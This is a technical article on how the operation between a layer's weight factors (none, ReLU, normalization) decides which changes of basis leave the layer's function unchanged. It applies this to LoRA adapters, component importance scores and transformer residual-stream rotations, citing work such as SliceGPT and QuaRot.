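# How operations between weight factors fix or free the hidden basis of a neural layer

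## Weight factors, changes of basis, and the test for what survives

A neural network turns an input vector into an output by multiplying it, over and over, by matrices of learned numbers, the weights. Between two multiplications there is usually some simple fixed operation. The smallest piece with this structure has two matrices and one operation:

f(x) = B φ(Ax)

The matrix A maps the input x to a vector of r numbers, φ acts on that vector, and B maps the result to the output. We call A and B the *factors* of the layer, the r-dimensional space between them its *inner space*, and the r entries of a vector there its *inner coordinates*. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), φ is an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero and keeps the rest, and the inner coordinates are called neurons. In a low-rank pair, φ is the identity, and the inner coordinates are called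 rank components. A is short and wide and B is tall and thin, so storing them takes much less space than storing the one large matrix that their product replaces.

People who study how networks work would like to read inner coordinates one at a time. This sometimes works. For example, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. But this approach only makes sense if the coordinates belong to the layer itself, rather than to one of many ways of writing its weights. Whether they do depends mostly on φ, the operation between the weight factors.

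### Different weights, same layer

When there is no operation φ between A and B, replacing A with RA and B with BR⁻¹, for any invertible r by r matrix R, changes the inner coordinates without changing any output, because BR⁻¹RA = BA.

The set of changes to the factors that leave the layer's function exactly unchanged is its *gauge freedom*, a term from physics for redundancy in a description. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) measures how much this redundancy can matter. Cain trained a small MLP on images of digits, then multiplied its hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and the classifier on top by the inverse. All predictions stayed the same, and the raw outputs changed by at most 0.000015, which is rounding error. But the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors, a standard measure of how alike two representations are, changed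 by 0.13 on average. The lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after had a mean Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members) of 0.72, so one or two of the ten neighbours typically dropped out.

Cain concludes that hidden representations in general are fixed only up to an invertible matrix R. That's right for the next matrix, B, but a bit hasty about the previous one, A. If a ReLU produced the hidden vector, then for most R no change to A makes the ReLU output R times what it did before. R then remains as an extra matrix that the original architecture doesn't contain, and gauge freedom in the sense used here allows changes only to A and B. So R counts as a gauge freedom only if some change to A before φ has the same effect as applying R after it.

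Three sets of matrices come up again and again as answers:

- GL(r), the general linear group, contains every invertible r by r matrix. These can rotate, stretch and shear.
- O(r), the orthogonal group, contains those that preserve lengths, i.e. rotations and reflections.
- The monomial matrices are permutation matrices times invertible diagonal ones. They relabel coordinates and rescale them (possibly flipping signs) but never mix two together.

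For r = 1000, GL(r) has a million continuous dimensions, O(r) has 499,500, and the monomial matrices have 1000, one scale per coordinate. If only monomial matrices survive, "neuron 5" still refers to a specific unit, but its label and scale are arbitrary. So if neuron 5 has the value 3 and neuron 9 has the value 0.3, that is no evidence that neuron 5 matters more. Comparing their importance also requires looking at the output weights.

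A *privileged basis* is a set of axes that the layer's operations single out, so that rotating them changes the function or has an effect the next factor cannot undo. Elhage, Hume and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input of a language model. Applying a random linear map to the embedding and its inverse to the weights that follow replaces the original axes but leaves the model's behavior unchanged. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) similarly ties the term to directions that a function's form makes distinct.

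### Getting R through φ

Put R into the first factor, so that A becomes RA. The vector that arrives at φ is now Rz, where it used to be z = Ax. Suppose there is an invertible matrix S such that

φ(Rz) = S φ(z) for every z.

Then R goes into φ and comes out as S, and the second factor can cancel it. Replace B with BS⁻¹:

BS⁻¹ φ(RAx) = BS⁻¹S φ(Ax) = B φ(Ax).

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024) gives this derivation in one line, and the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) states the result for whole groups of matrices. If the layer computes Ax + b before φ, the derivation still holds, and b becomes Rb.

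S can differ from R. If φ squares each coordinate, tripling a coordinate before φ has the same effect as multiplying it by nine after. If φ is a symmetric bump like exp(−t²/2), flipping a coordinate's sign before φ has no effect, so S is the identity. With nothing between the factors, S equals R, and every R in GL(r) passes the test.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of matrices R that pass this test the *intertwiner group* of φ. It is a group because the product of any two members and the inverse of any member also pass. In a deep network, one can apply a different member at every hidden layer at once, and the network still computes the same function because the next set of weights cancels each change.

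They also show that nobody has to search for S when φ is an *elementwise function*, meaning one that applies the same scalar function to each coordinate separately. Feed in the standard basis vectors (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, …, 0) and so on, and the equation fixes S column by column:

S = φ(R) φ(I)⁻¹,

where φ acts on every entry of the matrix and I is the identity. (This needs φ(I) to be invertible, which holds for the usual activations.) For ReLU, φ(I) is just I, so the only candidate for S is R with its negative entries set to zero. What remains is to check whether the candidate works on all the other vectors. It usually doesn't. Godfrey and colleagues prove that for essentially any nonlinear elementwise φ only monomial matrices pass, and often not all of those. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the outcome for activations in current use: permutations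 alone for GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, and permutations with rescaling for ReLU.

### A 45-degree rotation

The smallest example has r = 2 and both factors equal to the identity, so f(x) = φ(x). Let R rotate the plane by 45 degrees counterclockwise, let the second factor rotate back by the same angle, and let the input be (0, 1).

With φ the identity, the rotation takes (0, 1) to about (−0.71, 0.71) and the rotation back returns (0, 1). Nothing has happened.

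With ReLU in between, the original layer also gives (0, 1), since neither entry is negative. In the rotated layer, the ReLU receives (−0.71, 0.71) and sets the negative entry to zero, which leaves (0, 0.71). Rotating that back gives (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1), so the rotated layer computes a different function.

Rotating back fails, and so would any other matrix S. The unrotated ReLU sends the input (0, −1) to (0, 0), which every S leaves at (0, 0). But the 45-degree rotation takes (0, −1) to (0.71, −0.71), which the ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). So φ(Rz) is nonzero where Sφ(z) has to be zero. The same input rules out most other angles, and (−1, 0) rules out the rest, so among rotations of the plane only the trivial one passes. Swapping the two coordinates also passes, as does stretching either of them by a positive factor.

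Godfrey and colleagues ran a version of this on a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) to about 87% accuracy. They multiplied the weights of one layer by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs to see whether accuracy would recover. Accuracy fell much less when the matrix was a permutation with positive scaling than when it was a random orthogonal matrix. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports a similar experiment, in which a layer was rotated and frozen and the rest of the network was retrained. Accuracy again fell significantly, and it fell further when the rotated layer was later in the network. These are old results on small networks, but the algebra behind them doesn't depend on size. The experiments add to the algebra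 by showing that retraining the later layers did not produce even a good approximate workaround.

### Particular weights can allow more

A matrix R that passes the test gives a symmetry of the layer for every A and every B, but an R that fails the test can still give a symmetry for a particular layer's weights.

The simplest example is a column of zeros in B. The corresponding inner coordinate never reaches the output, so its row in A can be anything. Another example uses pairs of ReLU neurons with opposite weights. For any number t, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. So if two neurons have weight vectors w and −w, and B subtracts the second's output from the first's, together they compute the linear function w·x. Lim and colleagues use this trick, which also works for GELU and SiLU, to build a linear map out of a two-layer network. A layer built entirely from such pairs regains much of the linear case's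 freedom.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, study a layer of this kind. It has four ReLU neurons whose unit weight vectors point in four directions of the plane, 90 degrees apart. If all four vectors rotate by the same angle θ and the readout rotates with them, the layer still recovers its input perfectly. When the columns of B are the four weight vectors, each pair of opposite neurons returns the component of x along its own line, and the two components add up to x for every θ. Yet the new weight vectors are mixtures of the old ones (cos θ times one plus sin θ times its neighbour), which a monomial matrix can produce only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees.

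The inner coordinates look very different from one angle to another. At θ = 0, each of the four inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) activates a single neuron, and someone inspecting the layer would report four separate direction detectors. At 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons equally and neighbouring inputs share one, but the function is the same. Power activations provide a simpler example. If φ squares each coordinate and B adds the squares with equal weights, the output is the squared length of Ax, which rotating Ax does not change.

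So the test can refute a claim of uniqueness but can't establish one. A layer is *identifiable* if its function determines A and B up to permutation and scaling of the inner coordinates, and *finitely identifiable* if only finitely many other solutions exist. A single mixing matrix that passes the test shows that a layer is not identifiable. If every mixing matrix fails, other weights could still give the same function, and ruling them out takes a separate theorem, nearly always with conditions on the weights. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, a list of symmetries is complete only if the symmetries connect every pair of parameter settings that give the same function.

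The test misses nothing when the factors of both layers being compared are square and invertible. If a layer with factors A and B computes the same function as a layer with factors A′ and B′, and both use the same φ, then B φ(Ax) = B′ φ(A′x) for all x. Substituting x = A⁻¹z and multiplying on the left by B′⁻¹ gives φ(Rz) = Sφ(z), where R = A′A⁻¹ and S = B′⁻¹B. This argument, from Lim and colleagues' appendix, covers the 45-degree example, where both factors were the identity. It doesn't cover the four neurons, whose A has four rows and two columns, or most real layers, which aren't square either.

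### Three claims about axes

Saying that a layer "has a privileged basis" can mean that the formula singles out axes, that the layer's function determines its factors, or that the axes carry meaning. People easily infer each of these from the one before it, but the inference isn't valid.

The four-neuron example shows that a layer's formula can single out axes even when its function doesn't determine the weight factors. ReLU acts only along the coordinate axes, so the formula B ReLU(Ax) singles them out, and a generic rotation changes the function of a generic ReLU layer. But the function of the four-neuron layer is compatible with every angle θ, so the weights that produced it can't be recovered from the function alone.

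Algebra can't determine whether neurons are meaningful. The intertwiner group of φ, together with identifiability theorems, can settle the first two claims for each kind of operation one might put between the factors: nothing, a normalization, an elementwise activation, a power, a product of two projections, or an activation inside a compressed low-rank pair. But these results don't take into account what the data are about, so a layer could have perfectly determined neurons that each respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues say explicitly that a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features line up with it, and treat it as the minimum needed for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. They add that neurons matching one clean feature seem to be rare in large language models.

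Whether the axes carry meaning therefore has to be tested on trained models. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases*, which found that rotations could not be undone, also provides early evidence on this question. It compared neurons across separately trained networks, allowing for relabelling. At all but the narrowest widths, two trained networks matched each other less well than two random, untrained ones did. So each network depended on its own axes, and those axes differed between networks. The neurons may still be meaningful, but this result counts against the idea that training finds one natural set of units, which the privileged basis then displays.

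Trained models can also have special axes that their formula does not single out. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, and arbitrary linear maps carry everything into and out of it, so its coordinates should have no special status. But in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found extreme values concentrated in 20 to 60 of the 1280 coordinates at a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. The extreme values remained when they swapped the model's normalization for one that treats all rotated axes alike. They then rotated the whole modified model, and its loss barely changed, which confirms that its formula does not depend on the choice of axes. They suspect, but did not claim to have proved, that the cause is the training algorithm, Adam, which rescales the update of each weight separately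 and so depends on the basis in which the weights are stored.

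## Nothing between the factors: the low-rank pair

The case with no operation between the factors matters in practice mostly because of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a large model with few trainable parameters. LoRA freezes a trained weight matrix W and learns an update BA to add to it. For an m by n matrix W, B is m by r and A is r by n, so training adjusts (m + n)r numbers instead of mn. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) calls LoRA the standard approach to fine-tuning large models and gives a figure of 37.7 million trainable parameters for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

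After training, one can add BA to W and delete the two factors without changing the model's behavior. So its behavior depends on A and B only through their product.

### The r² free dimensions

Recall that every R in GL(r) is a gauge freedom when nothing stands between the factors:

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A).

R has r² entries that can vary independently, so this freedom has r² dimensions, which is 64 for a rank-8 adapter and 256 for a rank-16 one. A rank-8 pair for a 1024 by 1024 matrix has 16,384 parameters. The 64 dimensions are only 0.4% of that number, but they are enough to replace all eight rank components with different ones.

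*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that if A and B both have full rank r, any other rank-r pair with the same product comes from exactly one R. This is because the columns of the old B and the new B are bases of the same r-dimensional space, and exactly one invertible matrix turns the first basis into the second. A full-rank pair therefore has no symmetries that the test on φ alone would miss, unlike the four-neuron ReLU layer.

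(Adapters with an activation between the matrices lose most of this freedom, while Tucker and tensor-train layers, which chain more factors, have it in several places.)

Attention heads contain pairs of this kind too. A head multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix, averages the results over positions in the text, and multiplies by an output matrix. The averaging treats all coordinates alike, so any invertible R can be applied before or after it with the same result. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (Koike-Akino, 2026) writes this out. The query and key matrices also enter the attention scores only as a product, unless the model rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Many models do this, which puts an operation between the two factors. Kim notes that scaling one matrix up and the other down still leaves the scores unchanged in these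 models, but mixing coordinates in general does not.

A rank component is one column of B together with the matching row of A. The row is multiplied with the input to give a single number, the inner coordinate, and the column says which output direction that number goes to. Take a rank-2 update that doubles the first input coordinate and leaves the second alone, so that (x₁, x₂) goes to (2x₁, x₂). The obvious factorization has one component for each coordinate. Now shear the inner space with the matrix R whose rows are (1, t) and (0, 1). For any number t, this gives another pair of components with the same sum:

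| t | First component's output | Second component's output | Size of second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2x₁, 0) | (0, x₂) | 1 |
| 3 | (2x₁ − 3x₂, 0) | (3x₂, x₂) | 3.16 |
| 100 | (2x₁ − 100x₂, 0) | (100x₂, x₂) | 100.005 |

"Size" here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the component's matrix. The whole update has size 2.24 in every row.

On the input (0, 1), the first component outputs zero when t = 0 and (−3, 0) when t = 3. The second component's inner coordinate equals x₂ for every t, so someone who looked only at which inputs activate it would see no difference between the three rows, even though the direction it writes to changes. At t = 100, the outputs of the two components mostly cancel each other.

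### Deleting one component

People often measure how much a part of a network matters by removing it and seeing what changes. In the example, removing the second component changes the update by √(1 + t²), which can be any number from 1 upwards. The minimum, 1, is the smaller of the update's two singular values (2 and 1), which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions.

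Kim proves that this holds in general. Let BA have rank r ≥ 2 with full-rank factors, and pick any label i from 1 to r. As R runs over all invertible matrices, the amount by which deleting component i changes the product takes every value in

[σᵣ, ∞),

where σᵣ is the smallest nonzero singular value of BA.

The proof isn't hard to follow. After the change of basis, component i is B u vᵀ A, where u is the i-th column of R and vᵀ is the i-th row of R⁻¹. The only constraint on these two vectors is that v·u = 1, and every pair that satisfies it occurs for some R. So one can add to v any multiple of a vector perpendicular to u. The constraint still holds, and the component grows without limit. For the lower end, note that deleting a component leaves a sum of r − 1 components, which has rank at most r − 1. No matrix of such low rank is closer to BA than σᵣ. (Kim gets the same bound from the Cauchy–Schwarz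 inequality.)

This is a problem for importance scores, because component 5 could matter a lot in one factorization and not in another, although the two adapters are the same function. Deleting the component and measuring the outputs, the usual way to settle a disagreement between two scores, doesn't help here because "delete component 5" is a different intervention in each basis. Kim also shows that the set of components stays the same, up to relabelling, only if R is monomial, so any mixing changes at least one component.

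The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't show how far a typical R moves the scores. Kim has some measurements, mostly of a milder problem, from six trained adapters: three of rank 16 on DistilBERT for classifying sentence sentiment, and three of rank 8 on RoBERTa for detecting paraphrases. Kim scaled each component's column of B and row of A in opposite directions, which changed no predictions. Kim ranked the components before and after scaling by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, a common importance score. The median overlap between the two top-12 lists was 5 components for DistilBERT and 4 for RoBERTa.

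Rescaling changes only how each component's size is divided between A and B, not the component itself. So this failure comes from the score, and it is easy to fix by giving each column and its matching row equal length before computing gradients. With that fix, the overlap was complete in all six adapters. Mixing has no such fix. When Kim wrote seven classifier heads as low-rank pairs and included changes of basis that mix, the average effect of deleting a coordinate was 0.906 to 1.532 times its original value. These changes are far from infinite, but they are large enough to reorder components with similar effects.

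In the adapter experiments, pruning the lowest-scoring quarter of components before and after rescaling removed quite different sets, with a median Jaccard overlap of 0.401 for DistilBERT and 0.455 for RoBERTa. Yet the median difference in accuracy was only 0.34 percentage points for DistilBERT and zero for RoBERTa. This is reassuring for anyone who just wants a smaller adapter. But good accuracy after pruning evidently doesn't show that the score identifies the right components to remove, which is a problem for anyone trying to learn which components do what.

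One can safely measure any quantity that no R changes. Every such quantity is a function of the product BA, such as its rank, its singular values, or the space of outputs it can produce. Kim constructs a gradient score of this kind, which applies to the adapter as a whole and does not score individual components.

### Coordinates chosen by convention

One could object that the product BA does come with a natural set of components. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as

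BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ,

where the u's are perpendicular to each other and have length one, and so do the v's. If the singular values are all distinct, each term is unique (u and v can only flip sign together). In the example, the SVD picks out t = 0. So everyone who starts from the same update gets the same components, whatever factors training produced.

Taking the SVD of BA makes the components reproducible, which is useful, but it doesn't give them a special role in the layer. The SVD is unique because we require perpendicular directions, and the layer computes the same output whether or not its components are perpendicular. Another rule that also doesn't depend on how BA is factored can give different components. For example, we can find the components that account for the most output on actual data by taking the SVD of BA times the square root of the inputs' second-moment matrix.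 These generally differ from the components of BA's own SVD when the inputs are correlated.

The uniqueness can also be fragile. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two components gives an equally good SVD. If they are almost equal, small changes in the weights can turn the singular directions a lot. For example, the matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has the coordinate axes as its singular directions. Changing both zeros to 0.01 turns those directions by about 32 degrees.

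Conventions are still useful when several people combine their adapters. In federated learning, many clients train on their own data and a server merges the results. If two clients learn the same rank-one update but one stores it with both factors negated, averaging their factors gives zero. Chen, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Factor Aggregation*, therefore argue that the server shouldn't average raw factors. Their server first writes each client's B as UT, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors. U still depends on the client's basis, but the projection UUᵀ doesn't. The server uses these projections to build a shared set of axes, in which it averages the updates.

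To send the result back, the server takes an SVD and splits each singular value evenly between the two factors. It doesn't always send the components with the largest singular values. Chen and colleagues point out that clients with different data may benefit from different directions, so they reserve part of each client's rank for components that match its earlier updates.

A training objective can also select a basis. Ordinary weight decay, which penalizes the sum of all squared weights, narrows the choice by favoring factors of balanced size, but the penalty is the same for every rotation of the inner space. In *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking*, Doyle, Hu and colleagues (2025) narrow it further by adding noise. They learn a Gaussian distribution over each weight (a "posterior", in Bayesian terms) instead of a single value, and all weights in the same rank component share one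 noise level. The objective favors noise except where it hurts the fit, so noise dominates the useless components, which can then be pruned.

Their theorem says which R are compatible with such a distribution. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the r variances, shared by A and B. After the change of basis, the covariance in the inner space is R⁻¹DR⁻ᵀ for A and RᵀDR for B, and both must equal the same diagonal matrix. Setting them equal gives

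(RRᵀ) D (RRᵀ) = D,

and because RRᵀ is positive definite, this forces RRᵀ = I. So R has to be a rotation or reflection. Since RᵀDR must also be diagonal, R can mix only components with equal variance. If all variances differ, only relabelling and sign flips are left. The version that Doyle and colleagues actually train makes the noise proportional to each weight's own size, and they note that this additionally permits rescaling each component.

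All of this happens in the training objective. Run the adapter with the mean weights and it computes BAx, which is the same for every R. (If one samples noisy weights at test time instead, the scatter of the outputs does depend on the basis, but only because the noise does.)

Doyle and colleagues compared the selected basis with the SVD on two adapters, one for sentiment and one for textual entailment. They added the learned components from least to most noisy and measured how quickly the sum approached the full update. The rate was much closer to the SVD's than when the components were added in random orders. This is decent evidence that the noise levels carry information about which components are large. But the random orders used the same learned components, so the comparison tests the ranking and not the choice of basis.

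### The bases that training leaves behind

Perhaps ordinary training already settles on a particular basis on its own. Koike-Akino ran a relevant test while trying to reduce file size. If an adapter's factors were scrambled by an arbitrary R, undoing the scramble might make them easier to compress.

The test used a public rank-8 adapter for the language model Qwen3, which the program Zstandard compresses to 4,287,504 bytes. The best change of basis that the search found saved 857 bytes, just under 0.02%. Balancing the scales of the factors saved 838 bytes by itself, and the best pure rotation saved 64.

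As a control, Koike-Akino built a synthetic rank-4 history, a series of checkpoints in which a known mixing matrix had scrambled the factors. Undoing the scramble reduced the history's stored size from 6,162 bytes to 2,744, a saving of 55.5%, so the method can find a scrambled basis when there is one. This saving isn't comparable with the earlier percentage, which was for a single file, because it applies to the differences between successive files. A fairer comparison is with a real history of five successive checkpoints from another public adapter, where the search saved 97 bytes out of 60.57 million.

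Koike-Akino concludes that adapters can keep a stable basis as they train. That seems right and unsurprising, since each training step changes the factors only a little and nothing in the process would suddenly apply a large R to them. But an arbitrary basis from the random starting point would be just as stable if training never moved away from it. The single-file result is even weaker evidence, because the low-order digits of trained weights probably look random in most bases, in which case a compressor could save little space whether or not the current basis is special. Neither test compares adapters trained from different random starts, which would be necessary to find out whether training prefers certain components.

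### Rank one

The problem disappears when r = 1. An invertible 1 by 1 matrix is just a nonzero number c, so all that remains is

baᵀ = (cb)(aᵀ/c).

A rank-one adapter has only one component, so there is nothing to mix it with. The update determines the input direction a and the output direction b up to length and a shared sign, which makes the adapter identifiable even though it has no nonlinearity. The deletion theorem doesn't apply because it needs r ≥ 2. Deleting the only component removes the whole update, so the change is σ₁ in every factorization.

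This makes a rank-one adapter much more interpretable than one component of a rank-8 adapter. Its inner coordinate a·x is one number per token. If that number is 3 on one token and 0.3 on another, the adapter's output is ten times larger on the first. The number's sign is meaningful only together with b, and its size can't be compared directly with the number from another adapter because their scales are arbitrary, as they are for two neurons.

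Setting r = 1 forces everything the adapter learns for that matrix through a single number, which may well combine several unrelated things. The guarantee covers only one rank-one update per weight matrix. Two such updates on the same matrix add up to b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ. If the directions are independent, this is an ordinary rank-2 pair, and the merged update no longer determines which two components went into it.

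## A normalization between the factors: a nonlinearity that keeps rotations

A low-rank pair allows every invertible change of basis because nothing stands between its factors. Suppose that we now rescale the inner vector to a fixed length before it reaches B. Transformers do this many times on the way from input to output, which keeps the numbers from growing or shrinking out of control. Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and many other language models use RMSNorm (root mean square normalization), which has two steps. It divides the vector by its length, then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, the *gain*:

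RMSNorm(z) = Γ N(z), where N(z) = z/|z|

and Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains. (The usual definition divides by the root mean square of the entries instead of the length. The two differ by a constant factor √r, which the gains can absorb.)

### Which changes of basis pass

We first apply the test to N alone, without the gains. We assume that N(Rz) = S N(z) for every nonzero z, with R and S invertible.

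Take any z of length one. The left side has length one, so Sz has length one too. This holds for all such z, so S preserves lengths and belongs to O(r). The equation now reads Rz = |Rz| Sz, or

S⁻¹R z = |Rz| z.

So S⁻¹R scales every vector without turning it. The scale factor must be the same for all vectors, because if S⁻¹R scaled two independent vectors z and w by different factors, it would turn z + w. Therefore R = cS for some number c > 0. Conversely, every such R satisfies N(Rz) = S N(z), because N(cSz) = cSz/(c|z|) = S N(z).

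So exactly the positive multiples of orthogonal matrices pass, i.e. rotations, reflections and one common scale. Stretching a single coordinate fails. If R doubles the first coordinate, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same normalized versions with or without R, so S would have to be the identity. But N sends (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8), and after the stretch it sends (6, 4) to (0.83, 0.55). (ReLU has the opposite pattern: it allows unequal positive scalings and forbids rotations.)

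The same argument also rules out extra solutions for particular weights, at least in the simplest case. When r is at least 2 and all four factors have rank r, two layers B N(Ax) and B′ N(A′x) compute the same function only if A′ = cSA and B′ = BS⁻¹ for some orthogonal S. So the test on φ finds every solution here, as it does for a plain full-rank pair.

For r = 1000, this leaves 499,501 of GL(r)'s million dimensions. That is still a lot of freedom, but it does much less damage because rotations and a common scale preserve angles and ratios of lengths. The cosine similarity between two inner vectors is therefore now a property of the layer, and the kind of mixing that changed Cain's cosine similarities by 0.13 on average would no longer be allowed. Individual coordinates remain arbitrary because a rotation can move any direction onto the first axis.

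Real implementations add a small constant ε to the squared length to avoid dividing by zero. Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, prove that the rotation symmetry remains exact with ε included. The symmetry under a common scaling then holds only approximately, but the error is tiny for vectors much longer than √ε.

### Rotating a whole transformer

A transformer's residual stream h passes through a normalization each time a block reads it. A typical block computes

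h ← h + W_out σ(W_in Γ N(h)),

where σ stands for whatever happens inside the block, such as attention or an activation function. The gain Γ sits right next to W_in, so one can multiply the two into a single matrix W_inΓ and drop the gain from the formula. This is called *folding* the gain.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that after folding, any orthogonal matrix Q can rotate the entire stream without changing the model's output. The rotation replaces each embedding vector e with Qe, each W_in with W_inQᵀ, each W_out with QW_out, and the final output matrix W with WQᵀ. Biases added to the stream are also multiplied by Q. The stream then starts as Qh. Since N(Qh) = Q N(h), the new W_in cancels the rotation, and σ receives the same input as before. The new W_out rotates the block's output, so the stream after the addition is Q times what it was in the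 original model. The same happens at every block, and the new output matrix removes the rotation at the end. All the blocks have to use the same Q because they all add to the same vector.

For a stream with 4096 coordinates, as in the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this gives 8,386,560 dimensions of freedom. Elhage and colleagues' simplified argument for the residual stream ignores normalization. It would allow any invertible matrix, which gives about twice as many dimensions.

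Ashkboos and colleagues shrink models by using this freedom to rotate. They rotate the stream onto its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which it varies most, and delete the directions with the least variation. The effect of deleting a coordinate depends on the basis, as it did for the components of a LoRA adapter, so one can choose a basis in which deletion does little harm. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B and kept 99% of its performance on tasks given without worked examples.

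Another use is quantization, which stores numbers with very few bits. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values. If one coordinate of a vector is 100 and the others are around 1, spacing the 16 values widely enough to reach 100 rounds the other coordinates to zero. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) therefore rotates the stream with a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size. In 4096 dimensions, this spreads the 100 over all coordinates, with about 1.6 in each. With 4-bit weights and activations, the rotated Llama-2 70B kept 99% of its performance.

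These 2024 engineering results come from models that are now old, but they confirm the theorem at a scale too large to check by hand. If the computation depended on the axes of the residual stream, a random rotation would have ruined the models' outputs.

Yukhimchuk and colleagues use a secret rotation to protect privacy. A user rotates the embeddings of a text before sending them to a server, which runs a correspondingly rotated model. They use one gain for all coordinates, so no gain has to be folded into the weights. Without the rotation, an attacker who looked up the nearest public embeddings found the right token among the top ten over 35% of the time. With it, the attacks they tried reached at most 1.3%. They warn that the server still has access to the vectors' lengths and the distances between them, which a rotation preserves and which could support stronger attacks.

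A transformer's outputs can't reveal its residual axes either. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used only ordinary queries to extract the final output matrices of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, up to a change of basis, for under $20. They also show that one can in principle narrow the change of basis down to an unknown orthogonal matrix but, under some formal assumptions, no further. This fits the normalization result, since a final N puts all hidden vectors on a sphere and only orthogonal matrices keep them there.

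### If the gains stay where they are

Folding changes how the weights are stored but not what they compute, so we can ignore the gains when studying the function. But some records refer to the coordinates of the model as published, such as a list of the ten most important coordinates or a steering vector (a direction added to the stream to change the model's behavior). To carry such records over to a rotated model, we want the normalization to output Q times its old output and still have one gain per coordinate. The new gain matrix would have to be QΓQᵀ, which is usually not diagonal. For example, with gains 1 and 2 and a 45-degree rotation, its rows are (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5).

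Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, works out which Q keep the gain matrix diagonal. Signed permutations, which reorder coordinates and flip some of their signs, always do, because the flips before and after the gain cancel. Rotations do too if they mix only coordinates with equal gains. But the whole residual stream shares one Q, so two coordinates can mix only if their gains are equal in every normalization of the model. Sweeney checked five small public models from the Llama, SmolLM and TinyLlama families. Some individual normalizations had many equal gains, but no two coordinates had equal gains in every normalization of a model, so only signed permutations qualified.

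This makes the axes look far more fixed than they are. The restriction comes from requiring the gain to stay diagonal and the next matrix to absorb none of the change. Sweeney states that the result concerns the native form of the parameters, not what the model's function determines.

The signs still matter in practice, because people often forget them. Sweeney relabeled the residual coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B, flipped the signs of about half of them at random, and moved a LoRA adapter for classifying sentiment into the new coordinates. With the right labels and signs, the adapter's accuracy was 0.944, compared to 0.945 originally. With the right labels but no sign flips, it was 0.523, about the same as with no adapter. So even if one keeps the gains in place, "coordinate 17 is strongly positive" means nothing until someone fixes a sign convention.

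### LayerNorm and batch normalization

LayerNorm, which predates RMSNorm, also divides by the length, but it first subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one, and it adds a learned offset at the end. Subtracting the average removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). So, gains and offset aside, R can pass through LayerNorm if it maps this direction to itself and acts on the other r − 1 dimensions as a rotation or reflection with a common scale. R may also add any multiple of the all-ones vector, since LayerNorm subtracts it again. For r = 1000, the rotations of the remaining 999 dimensions still have 498,501 degrees of freedom.

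LayerNorm therefore singles out the all-ones direction, which makes the same angle with every coordinate axis, rather than any one axis. Sweeney shows that if the gains stay diagonal and are all different, permutations are still allowed, as is flipping the signs of all coordinates together. Flipping individual signs moves the all-ones direction. When Sweeney did this in GPT-2, the error in the model's raw outputs was 105.8, compared with about 0.0001 or less for permitted changes in several other models.

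The subtraction of the average, which singles out the all-ones direction, can also be folded into the weights. It is multiplication by the matrix M = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where d is the number of coordinates and 1 is the all-ones vector. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos and colleagues multiply M into the embeddings and into every matrix that writes to the stream. The stream then always has average zero, so LayerNorm's subtraction changes nothing. The gains fold into the next matrix and the offset into the next bias. The result is an RMSNorm transformer that computes the same function and allows every rotation.

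In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used the same conversion to compare separately trained models. They gradually blended the weights of two trained networks, looking for a path of intermediate models along which the loss stayed low. Matching neurons by permutation often wasn't enough. When they also rotated one model's residual stream to fit the other's, they found paths with little or no increase in loss, for both GPT-2 models and image transformers.

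Sweeney's comparison of Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B supports the same conclusion. The best relabeling of coordinates was worse at predicting one model's activations from the other's than guessing the average. A rotation explained 15% of the variance on new text, and a general linear map explained 47%. So the two models' activations are related, but not coordinate by coordinate.

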